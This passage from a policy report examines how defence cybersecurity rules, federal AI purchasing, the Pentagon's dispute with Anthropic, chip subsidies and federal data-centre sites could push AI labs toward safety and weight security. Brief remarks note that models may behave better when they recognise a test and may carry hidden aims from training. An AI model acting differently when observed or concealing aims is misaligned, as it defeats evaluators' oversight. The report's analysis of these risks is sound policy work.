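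There were also too few assessors. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* describes the situation about six months before the deadline. SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* cites a government count of roughly 100 approved assessors. Each assessor would have to complete about 255 assessments a year, or one every working day, to assess all 76,598 companies every three years. GAO had warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage, and that waiving the rule too often could undermine the scheme.

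### The suspension

On July 13, 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended Phase 2. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), argued that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contracting officers had to remove the requirement for outside assessments from open tenders and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The 110 controls stayed in force, and the Pentagon went back to relying on self-assessments and a few inspections of its own.

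Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that more than half of about 1,100 responses to a public consultation supported the pause, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. Contractors have an interest in fewer checks, however. Internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from defence companies, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which draws on reporting by Federal News Network. Some companies complained about assessors' fees, but many pointed to software licences, specialised systems, documentation and confusion over which files needed protection. Most of those are costs of controls that contractors had already promised to maintain, which complicates the Pentagon's case for the pause.

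A Pentagon task force then outlined possible reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems lists clearer labelling of sensitive files, credit for meeting other security standards and a narrower Phase 2. None of these had official approval at the end of October, and the scheme remains in Phase 1. A company that paid $102,000 to be certified early now competes with companies that waited, so contractors will respond more slowly to the next deadline.

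### False statements about security

The government's main legal tool against false self-assessments is the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who reports the fraud can receive up to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* notes that the company can be liable even if nobody breaks into its network.

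| Settlement in 2025 | Amount | What the government said was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raytheon and Nightwing, May | $8.4 million | Used an internal system on 29 contracts and subcontracts without the required controls or a written security plan |
| MORSE Corp, March | $4.6 million | Reported a score of 104 when its real score was far lower |
| Aero Turbine and its owner, July | $1.75 million | Lacked required controls on an Air Force contract and gave a software firm in Egypt access to sensitive files |
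| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, September | $875,000 | Ran a laboratory without antivirus software and reported a score of 98 for a computing environment that did not really exist |
| Swiss Automation, December | $421,000 | Failed to protect drawings of parts it made for military suppliers |

Self-assessments can be far from accurate. MORSE had given itself a score of 104, but an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142. MORSE left the 104 on record until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. It admitted these facts, whereas the Raytheon and Georgia Tech settlements resolved allegations that no court had tested.

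The government recovered $52 million from cybersecurity cases of this kind in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to Pacific CMMC Intelligence's *The November 2026 Deadline Is Real* (2026), a compliance firm's newsletter. Even if all of it had come from the 76,598 companies that needed a Level 2 certificate, the average would be less than $700 each. That gives companies little reason to spend $100,000 or more, though getting caught could ruin a small one. The $8.4 million settlement was less than an hour's sales for RTX, Raytheon's parent.

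*DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) argues that the suspension could expose contractors to more of these cases. A company that would have learned of its mistakes from an assessor may now keep certifying a wrong score. But the law punishes only knowing or reckless falsehoods, so it does little about companies that are honestly mistaken. Such companies seem common. In June, consultants interviewed for *Consultants Warn of Overconfidence as CMMC Phase 2 Deadline Looms* (Heckmann, 2026) said that many contractors were unprepared and overconfident.

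### What made contractors spend

The Pentagon gave suppliers a clear list of controls and threatened them with losing contracts if they didn't comply, but for years nobody checked whether they did, so the threat was mostly empty. Many companies started to prepare seriously only when an outside assessment was approaching. Complaints about the cost of the controls also suggest that many companies had not complied, because a company that had followed the rules since 2017 would already have paid for most of them.

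Contractors did not cut back when the Pentagon paused its requirement for outside assessments. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it. Their security spending had hardly changed. Redspin probably reached the more committed companies, and some may have expected the requirement to return. Large contractors also demand certificates from their own suppliers, which CSIS compares to buying insurance, so a small supplier without one could still lose contracts after the pause.

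The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has compared similar companies with and without an outside assessment, the way the British tax study compared companies on either side of a size limit. The incentive for a single company is easy to calculate. For a machine shop with sales of $5 million a year, $3 million of it from defence work, an assessment costing $102,000 every three years comes to $34,000 a year, or about 1 percent of its defence sales. Most such companies would pay if they believed they would otherwise lose that work.

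Spending more on compliance may also improve security less than it appears to. Davies complained that an assessment describes a company on a single day, while attackers keep changing their methods, and that CMMC covered only data and so left out the machines on a factory floor.

### Protecting model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, stored in files. A thief who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards, or train the safeguards away. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop.

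| Security level | Attacker | Rough resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Days of work and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker | Weeks of work and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same state's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

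Many of RAND's recommendations would fit easily into a contract, such as keeping weights on a small number of monitored systems, limiting how many employees can reach them and hiring hackers to test a lab's defences. An assessor could check all of these. But RAND judged that no lab could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would take years and need government help. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers, which would put the measures at about level 3.

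The Pentagon's existing scheme would not protect AI model weights. Controlled unclassified information excludes material a company creates for itself and keeps on its own systems, so the weights of a commercial chatbot generally fall outside the rules even if the Pentagon uses the chatbot. The contract rule also exempts purchases made up entirely of off-the-shelf products (Federal Register, 2025), and an ordinary subscription to an AI model might qualify. A lab could therefore get a perfect score for protecting the government's files while storing its own weights on a poorly secured server.

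Congress has started to address this. Defense and Munitions (2025) reported that the draft of the 2026 defence bill would cover AI data. Section 1513 of the final law, signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI systems it buys, including protection for model weights, and to add these standards to its contract rules, building on schemes such as CMMC. Seven months later, the Pentagon stopped requiring outside assessments under CMMC. If it does the same for AI, it will rely on the labs' own statements that they protect model weights as required.

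Outside defence, the federal government sets few cybersecurity requirements for AI labs. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May before companies had to comply. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it lets them choose the measures.

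### The revenue at stake

In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's was for one year, and a contract of that size would be at most about 0.5 percent of its roughly $40 billion annual revenue. Anthropic's, which predated its dispute with the Pentagon, was for two years. That is up to $100 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of its revenue at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026. These figures leave out sales through other contractors and to civilian agencies, but the shares would be small even if they were several times larger.

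The machine shop depended on passing for 60 percent of its sales. A lab facing a $400 million security upgrade to keep $100 million of sales would do better to give up the contract, unless it valued the upgrade for other reasons. Most labs do, to some extent, because stolen model weights could help a competitor.

The Pentagon could also apply the condition to its suppliers, so that any contractor using AI for defence work had to buy it from a certified lab. If 200,000 companies spent an average of $50,000 a year on AI, $10 billion of sales would depend on certification. The rule would also reach labs that never deal with the Pentagon directly. However, labs might expect a waiver if they all failed, because the Pentagon can easily replace one machine shop among thousands but would struggle to do without every leading model.

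A shortage of assessors should matter less for AI labs than it did for contractors because there are so few labs, although few people outside intelligence agencies know how to imitate a determined state attacker. The government could employ the assessors itself, as it planned to do at CMMC's third level, so that labs did not choose their own.

### Security and alignment in a contract

A contract can require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, and an assessor can test this by trying to copy them without a second person's approval. A clause forbidding a model to deceive its users can't be tested this way, because nobody has a list of measures that would make a model honest. Assessors can question the model, but it may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

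Cybersecurity is also an older field than AI alignment. NIST could draw on decades of experience with break-ins when it wrote its list of security requirements. Companies often discover a security failure when somebody steals their data, whereas a lab might not learn for years that a training method had produced a model with hidden aims. An alignment contract could at least specify procedures, such as giving an independent evaluator access to each new model for a month before release. An assessor can confirm that the evaluator had this access, but the evaluator may still have missed something important.

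## Federal AI purchasing and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Through its cybersecurity rules, the Pentagon threatens suppliers with lost contracts to make them more careful. In early 2026 it made a much stronger threat of this kind against Anthropic, a frontier lab, to make it drop two limits on military use of its model, but Anthropic refused. The dispute provides more evidence than any other case of how much pressure federal purchasing can put on a frontier lab, though the Pentagon was not using that pressure to promote safety.

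### Anthropic's contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI and Google made similar offers that month, so the labs evidently wanted a foothold in government more than the revenue.

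Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon were already looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon installed it.

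### The Pentagon's demand

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was written without anticipating what AI can do. On January 9, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

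Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Neither man cited a legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out to contractors the following Monday in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*.

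On March 4, Anthropic received two formal letters, each based on a different law, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic challenged each letter in a separate court on March 9.

| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
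| First ruling | Suspended the measures, March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation, April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, September 25 |
| Next step | Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected a government appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, October 13 |

The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. MeriTalk reported in April, after the two courts had split, that contractors could still use Claude for other customers and that civilian agencies could keep buying it. The Washington case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive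 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon's case rests on a memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research. He argued that because a lab trains each new version of its model, it could build its objections to some lawful uses into the next version without telling the customer. Michael also said that Anthropic had suggested in December that officials phone the company whenever they needed an exception to its limits, which no commander would want to do in the middle of an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Anthropic called that a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no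 objection.

Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's argument that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. At the appeal hearing, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

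In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and contract terms, but objects that the Pentagon used a law against hostile saboteurs to punish Anthropic for its public positions. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also noted that Pentagon staff and cloud providers test every new version of Claude before anyone uses it in operations.

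Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco agreed with Anthropic on nearly everything, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a hearing. The strongest evidence was the Pentagon's own behaviour. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

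The Washington court applied the 2018 law, which defines risk more broadly. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the majority thought Anthropic's motives irrelevant. In the majority's view, a supplier is a risk if it may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do what the Pentagon needs, and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering deception, not open restrictions on use. Anthropic requested a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

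Michael's worry about retraining is reasonable, but it applies to every lab. Safety researchers share it when they look for behaviour that training has hidden in a model. A buyer who took the risk seriously would ask all its suppliers for training records and early access to new versions. If the Washington ruling stands, a future defence secretary could perhaps exclude a lab because intruders could tamper with its models, a reason that seems closer to what Congress intended in 2018.

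### What rival labs accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Days earlier, xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections, but it handled them differently. The published parts of its contract allow all lawful purposes and refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also kept its own safety filters and limited the model to cloud servers so that nobody could install it on a drone. After criticism from the public and its own staff, it added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Press reports in April described a similar Google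 agreement covering any lawful government purpose.

A contract that forbids what the law already forbids gives the lab little control, because the government interprets the law and can change its own policies. But OpenAI's filters might stop some misuse that Anthropic's purely contractual limits could not. Outsiders cannot tell which arrangement restrains the Pentagon more, since the work is classified.

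Competition between labs made the Pentagon's position much stronger and rewarded the labs that asked for fewer limits on how the military used their models. The same competition could help a government that wanted safer models, because a lab that refused outside testing would risk losing the work to one that agreed.

### The revenue at stake

Anthropic's revenue was $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and would be about $50 billion for the year if the fourth quarter only matched the third. Anthropic said in court that it feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue in total. The $3 billion in the table is an assumed value for that total.

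| Measure | Sales affected | Share of 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the Pentagon contract | up to $100 million a year | 0.2 percent |
| Ban across federal agencies and defence contractors | about $3 billion | 6 percent |
| Boycott by every company that supplies the military | up to about $25 billion | nearly half |

The last row takes Hegseth's announcement literally. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan, and all three sell to the Pentagon. Amazon and Google also rent Anthropic much of its computing power, and each owned at least 10 percent of the company in April. Some customers could have bought directly from Anthropic instead, but Anthropic could not have operated without chips. Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott of Anthropic, and the formal letters did not include one.

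Anthropic's $3 billion estimate deserves some scepticism, because the company gave it in a lawsuit where a bigger loss helped its case. But there are signs of real damage. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

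Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was still more than 13 times what it had been a year earlier. However, Lin had suspended most of the ban by late March, so this growth does not show that the company could have withstood the full ban.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic made its main concessions during the negotiations, before Hegseth threatened it. It has kept the two limits ever since and has lost its defence business as a result. The stronger threat did not change the company's position, at least on a point it regarded as central to its purpose. A lab might well yield on something it cared about less, such as how often it lets outsiders test its models.

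There is no sign that the dispute changed what Anthropic spends on safety, and the Pentagon never asked the company to change it. The dispute did interrupt some cooperation. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build a filter for questions about nuclear weapons in 2025, issued stop-work orders to the company, though it isn't clear whether they covered that project.

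The government also found Anthropic hard to do without, because a buyer that needs the best model can't easily avoid the lab that makes it. In April the company released Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity skills, to selected partners for defensive work. Within weeks, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

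### Purchasing rules for civilian agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the AI rules for federal agencies outside the Pentagon. It issued two memos in April 2025. One covers the use of AI and is strictest about "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and keep a person responsible for it. They had a year to comply or stop using the system.

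The other memo, on purchasing, requires contracts to let the agency keep testing and monitoring the system, and to bar the supplier from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Agencies must also favour American products and avoid depending on a single supplier. The memo has applied to new tenders since about October 2025 but exempts national security systems, so it would not have governed most of the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic.

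A third memo, in December 2025, carried out Trump's order against "woke AI". Language models that agencies buy must follow two "unbiased AI" principles by answering factual questions truthfully and staying ideologically neutral. Suppliers must at least provide an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and limitations, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests, but the memo discourages them from demanding model weights.

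The large labs already publish most of these documents. The memos require almost no information about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it deceives its evaluators or how well the lab protects its weights. On security, agencies rely mainly on a federal approval scheme for cloud services. Claude received the scheme's highest level of approval in June 2025. However, the scheme protects the government's data and not the model, as do the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules.

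Agencies could easily add dangerous-capability test results to the list of documents they require, and the requirement would reach every lab that sells them a language model. It would probably add little spending at first, because the leading labs already run such tests. But it would make stopping harder for those labs and put pressure on labs that publish less.

In March 2026, GSA published a draft clause for its AI contracts that would have given the government the right to use a system for any lawful purpose and stopped suppliers' own policies from blocking its requests. The draft also included useful protections, such as prompt reporting of security incidents and a ban on training with government data. A draft is weaker evidence than a rule in force, but this one would have extended the Pentagon's demand to civilian agencies. It is also in tension with the December memo, under which a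 lab must hand over its acceptable-use policy, the kind of document that sets limits like Anthropic's.

### Leverage through contractors and states

If Anthropic keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it makes at most $40 million a year from the Pentagon contract. On the same assumption, it makes $1.2 billion a year from the $3 billion of sales that depend on agencies and contractors. That is close to the company's current spending on safety computing, which is roughly estimated at $1.4 billion.

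A purchasing condition that extended to contractors could therefore pay for a great deal of safety work, but the government would have to apply it lawfully. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may pick its own suppliers, and the Washington court also accepted that it may keep a product out of the systems its contractors run for it. Neither court approved a ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with a lab, and trade associations told Lin that even the threat of one had frozen partnerships and left their members unsure of the rules. A safety condition would cause less disruption if contractors had a year's notice and a list of approved models.

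States buy less than the federal government, but they also buy for universities, hospitals and schools, and they need not follow federal decisions. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to develop certifications in which AI suppliers would explain their safeguards against misuse. The state would also make its own judgement about any company that the federal government labels a supply-chain risk. That could soften federal pressure on a lab that strictly limits how its models are used. If other states copied the certification, it could also become a modest safety condition for selling to them. But if each state wrote its own questionnaire, the result would mostly be paperwork, and a small state is unlikely to get a lab to change a model.

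### Arbel's safety charter

Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would reward careful labs instead of threatening others. Labs that showed leadership in safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government datasets for safety research. Arbel cites the Anthropic dispute as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to a market leader.

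The dispute is weaker evidence for a purchasing preference than it appears, because the Pentagon threatened to take away business far beyond its own contract, while a preference only improves a lab's chance of winning new contracts. If agencies spent $2 billion a year on AI models, divided equally among four labs, and the charter raised one lab's share from 25 to 35 percent, that lab would gain $200 million a year in sales and, at a 40 percent margin, $80 million in profit. That would pay for a lot of independent testing, but not for the $400 million security upgrade in the earlier examples. If all four labs qualified, none would gain sales.

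The other benefits may be worth more. Anthropic needed 18 months to get its facility clearance, and a smaller developer that could get one in six months would enter the classified market a year sooner. Government data could directly support safety evaluations that labs cannot do alone, since only people with classified knowledge can tell whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous. A lab could not easily use that knowledge to improve its product.

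Verifying compliance would raise the same problems as it would for a condition on a tax credit. Purchasing also carries a risk of its own, because the official who grants a privilege can withdraw it. Anthropic had a clearance and the highest cloud approval, and by the court's account its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, apart from the argument over its limits. It lost most of this within a week. A lab deciding whether to spend $100 million on qualifying for the charter would have to consider whether the next administration or defence secretary would honour it.

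A charter run by the buyer might also reward the wrong things. The Pentagon could define a safe supplier as one that never refuses a lawful order, which would rank a lab with strict limits on weapons below one with none. Congress could reduce that risk by listing the benefits in a statute and having NIST do the verification. It could also bar agencies from holding a lab's published limits on use against it when they award charter status. The Pentagon could still buy from another supplier, and its January policy would require it to do so if the lab kept those limits.

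## Chip subsidies, federal land and cheap compute

Government contracts bring in only a small part of a frontier lab's revenue, so the threat of losing them has limited effect. Labs need computing power, and the land and electricity to run it, much more than they need these contracts. Governments already subsidise chip factories, and the US government owns large sites with power lines and water. It could require labs to do more safety work in return for cheaper compute or the use of these sites. It has attached conditions to chip subsidies since 2022, and for six months in 2025 it planned to attach safety conditions to sites for AI data centres. The main objection is that cheaper compute also speeds up capability research.

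### Conditions in the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion, mostly for grants to companies that build chip factories in the United States. It also created a tax credit (section 48D of the tax code) worth 25 percent of the cost of a factory and its equipment. Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in July 2025.

Congress barred any company that takes a grant from materially expanding its chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. The Commerce Department set the threshold at a 5 percent increase in capacity for plants making advanced chips and 10 percent for plants making older chips, with an exception for older chips sold mainly in the local market. A company that breaks the rule may have to repay the whole grant.

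The tax credit has a similar clawback. If a company makes a prohibited expansion within ten years, it must repay the entire credit unless it abandons the expansion within 45 days of being told to. If a company earned a $7 billion credit on a $20 billion factory, a prohibited expansion of its plant in China would have to be worth more than $7 billion to justify losing the credit, even if it added little capacity.

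The Commerce Department added other conditions in 2023 for companies that wanted more than $150 million. They had to submit a plan to give workers access to childcare. They also had to share part of any profits far above their forecasts, up to 75 percent of the grant.

Chipmakers complained, but most of the large ones signed. The chairman of Taiwan's TSMC said in 2023 that some conditions were unacceptable, and South Korea's government asked for a looser limit on expansion in China, where Samsung and SK Hynix have large plants. The department kept the limit at 5 percent. By the end of 2024 TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had signed final agreements, TSMC's for $6.6 billion. Micron arranged for the YMCA to run a childcare centre near its Idaho headquarters, although a company short of workers might have done that anyway.

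No chipmaker is publicly known to have lost a grant or credit for expanding in China. This is only weak evidence that the limit on expansion worked, because US export controls were already making it hard to equip advanced factories there. But the limit was easy to check, since a new production line is hard to hide.

The conditions the department added were less durable. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned $8.9 billion of unpaid awards to Intel into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. It also cancelled the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received, but kept limits on expansion in certain countries. A safety condition would probably last longer if Congress wrote it into the law.

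### The January 2025 order on federal sites

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed an order offering federal land for AI data centres. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) required the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three suitable sites by the end of February. They were to choose developers by the end of June, so that the data centres could run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

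The developers would get no money. They would have to pay market rent and cover the cost of environmental reviews, new power lines and the eventual removal of the buildings. They would also have to buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour. The main inducement was speed, because agencies would try to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025. If a $100 billion campus earned a tenth of its cost each year, opening a year earlier would bring in an extra $10 billion.

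In return, the departments were to put several safety terms into the leases:

- The developer would follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including standards for protecting model weights.
- It would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, to support research and evaluations of the risks posed by models at the site.
- It would report who had invested in the project, and keep out investors whom the government considered a security risk.
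- It would take part in regular assessments of what the models meant for national security.

The evaluation term covered any model that a lab developed, ran or stored at the site, even if it was trained elsewhere. But the term required only cooperation with testing, so a lab could still release a model that had done badly. The departments could also leave out a term if they thought it would not serve national security or the public interest.

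Another weakness was that only the data centre's owner or operator had to sign. Labs often rent from a separate company that owns and runs the building but knows little about its tenants' models. A better rule would make the lab sign too.

### What replaced the order

President Trump left the order in force for six months. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites and asked companies for ideas (*DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, 2025). The law firm Perkins Coie found the request, which kept the 2027 target for starting operations, largely consistent with Biden's order. But the department did not invite formal proposals before the order's deadlines passed, so no developer signed a lease with the safety terms. There is therefore no evidence of how a lab would have reacted to them.

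Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which also offers federal land and faster permits. Unlike Biden's order, it directs the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify by committing $500 million in investment or by adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The new order has no terms on evaluating models or protecting their weights.

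The next day the Energy Department chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina (Clifford, 2025, *US Selects Four Sites on Federal Lands for AI Data Centers*). It invited proposals for them between September and the end of October. It planned to judge bidders for the Oak Ridge, Tennessee, site on their technology, finances and plans for getting permits (Department of Energy, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*).

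| Site | Position by the autumn of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (not one of the four) | SB Energy, owned by SoftBank, is developing a 10-gigawatt campus, with OpenAI as tenant |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield is to build a 1.8-gigawatt campus by 2031, in a project costing more than $100 billion |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum is negotiating a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | The department has turned down all proposals for now |

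The Savannah River entry comes from ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), and the Oak Ridge entry comes from Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The published terms of the two big projects concern electricity, jobs and cleaning up old uranium plants. At Portsmouth, SB Energy is paying $4.2 billion for transmission lines with the local utility, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). The leases may contain unpublished security terms.

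OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would take about 8 gigawatts at Portsmouth. It signed a 20-year lease, backed by a $105 billion guarantee from the chipmaker Nvidia (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI and Nvidia join forces for new enormous Ohio data center*). The campus covers private land and land controlled by the Energy Department, and SB Energy will own and operate the buildings (Channel Insider, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing*, 2026). Biden's order would have required SB Energy, but perhaps not OpenAI, to sign the evaluation agreement.

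The local government negotiated stricter financial terms than Washington seems to have. Pike County (2026) has proposed exempting each building from property tax for 15 years in return for payments of about $1.5 billion. SB Energy would owe $120 million of that by 2029 even if no building was operating. If a rural county can get a developer to accept payment deadlines, a federal department could probably get the same developer to accept a schedule of security inspections.

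### OpenAI's request for the chip credit

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to support extending the 35 percent chip credit to companies that make AI servers or electrical grid equipment, or that build AI data centres. It argued that the credit would lower the cost of capital and speed up construction, and also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*.

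Granting the request could be very expensive. If it covered everything at the Paducah campus, including the chips, the credit would cost at least $35 billion. At the same cost per gigawatt, OpenAI's share of the Portsmouth campus would cost about $440 billion and earn about $155 billion in credits. That is about four-fifths of the $188.9 billion that the research credit will cost for all American companies over five years. The Portsmouth estimate is rough because Paducah's budget also covers power plants.

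The request became a political problem within days. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said on November 5 that the government could provide a "backstop" for financing chips. The next day Altman wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

In a January 28, 2026 letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, argued that OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of spending over eight years and could fall $300 billion short (Senator Warren's office, 2026). She asked whether OpenAI still wanted the credit, whether the credit should cover chips, how much loan guarantees would reduce the company's borrowing costs and whether the company would share any gains with the public, but none of her questions concerned safety.

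As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have widened the credit to cover data centres. The CHIPS Act limits the credit to projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, so OpenAI would now need Congress to extend that deadline too. The company later asked to count rented computers toward the research credit, a narrower request that would not need a new law.

### Safety conditions on a data centre credit

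If Congress extended the credit, it could copy the clawback from the CHIPS Act. The owner of a data centre would have to repay the credit if a lab using the building broke certain safety rules within ten years. The owner would therefore write those rules into the lab's lease, much as a clean-energy developer makes its contractors keep payroll records.

The rules would have to be as easy to check as whether a company has built a new production line in China. Rules on the security of model weights and on evaluators' access would meet that standard, as they would in a purchasing contract, but a rule that models must be "aligned" would not.

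The sums are large enough to pay for almost any safety measure. A credit of $35 billion would cover the $400 million security upgrade from the earlier examples more than 80 times over. But a threat to claw back that much might not be credible. If a lab failed an inspection, the government would have to either ignore the failure or demand $35 billion from a company that thousands of jobs depended on. Smaller penalties for smaller failures would be easier to enforce.

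Brookfield and SB Energy also agreed to build without the credit. Paying them 35 percent of the cost would mostly reward construction they already plan, so the government would in effect be buying the safety conditions for $35 billion. Land and permits would cost the government far less. The Energy Department was still completing the Portsmouth and Paducah leases in August, according to Pounds, and could add security and evaluation terms to any lease it has not yet signed.

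### A model of the race between labs

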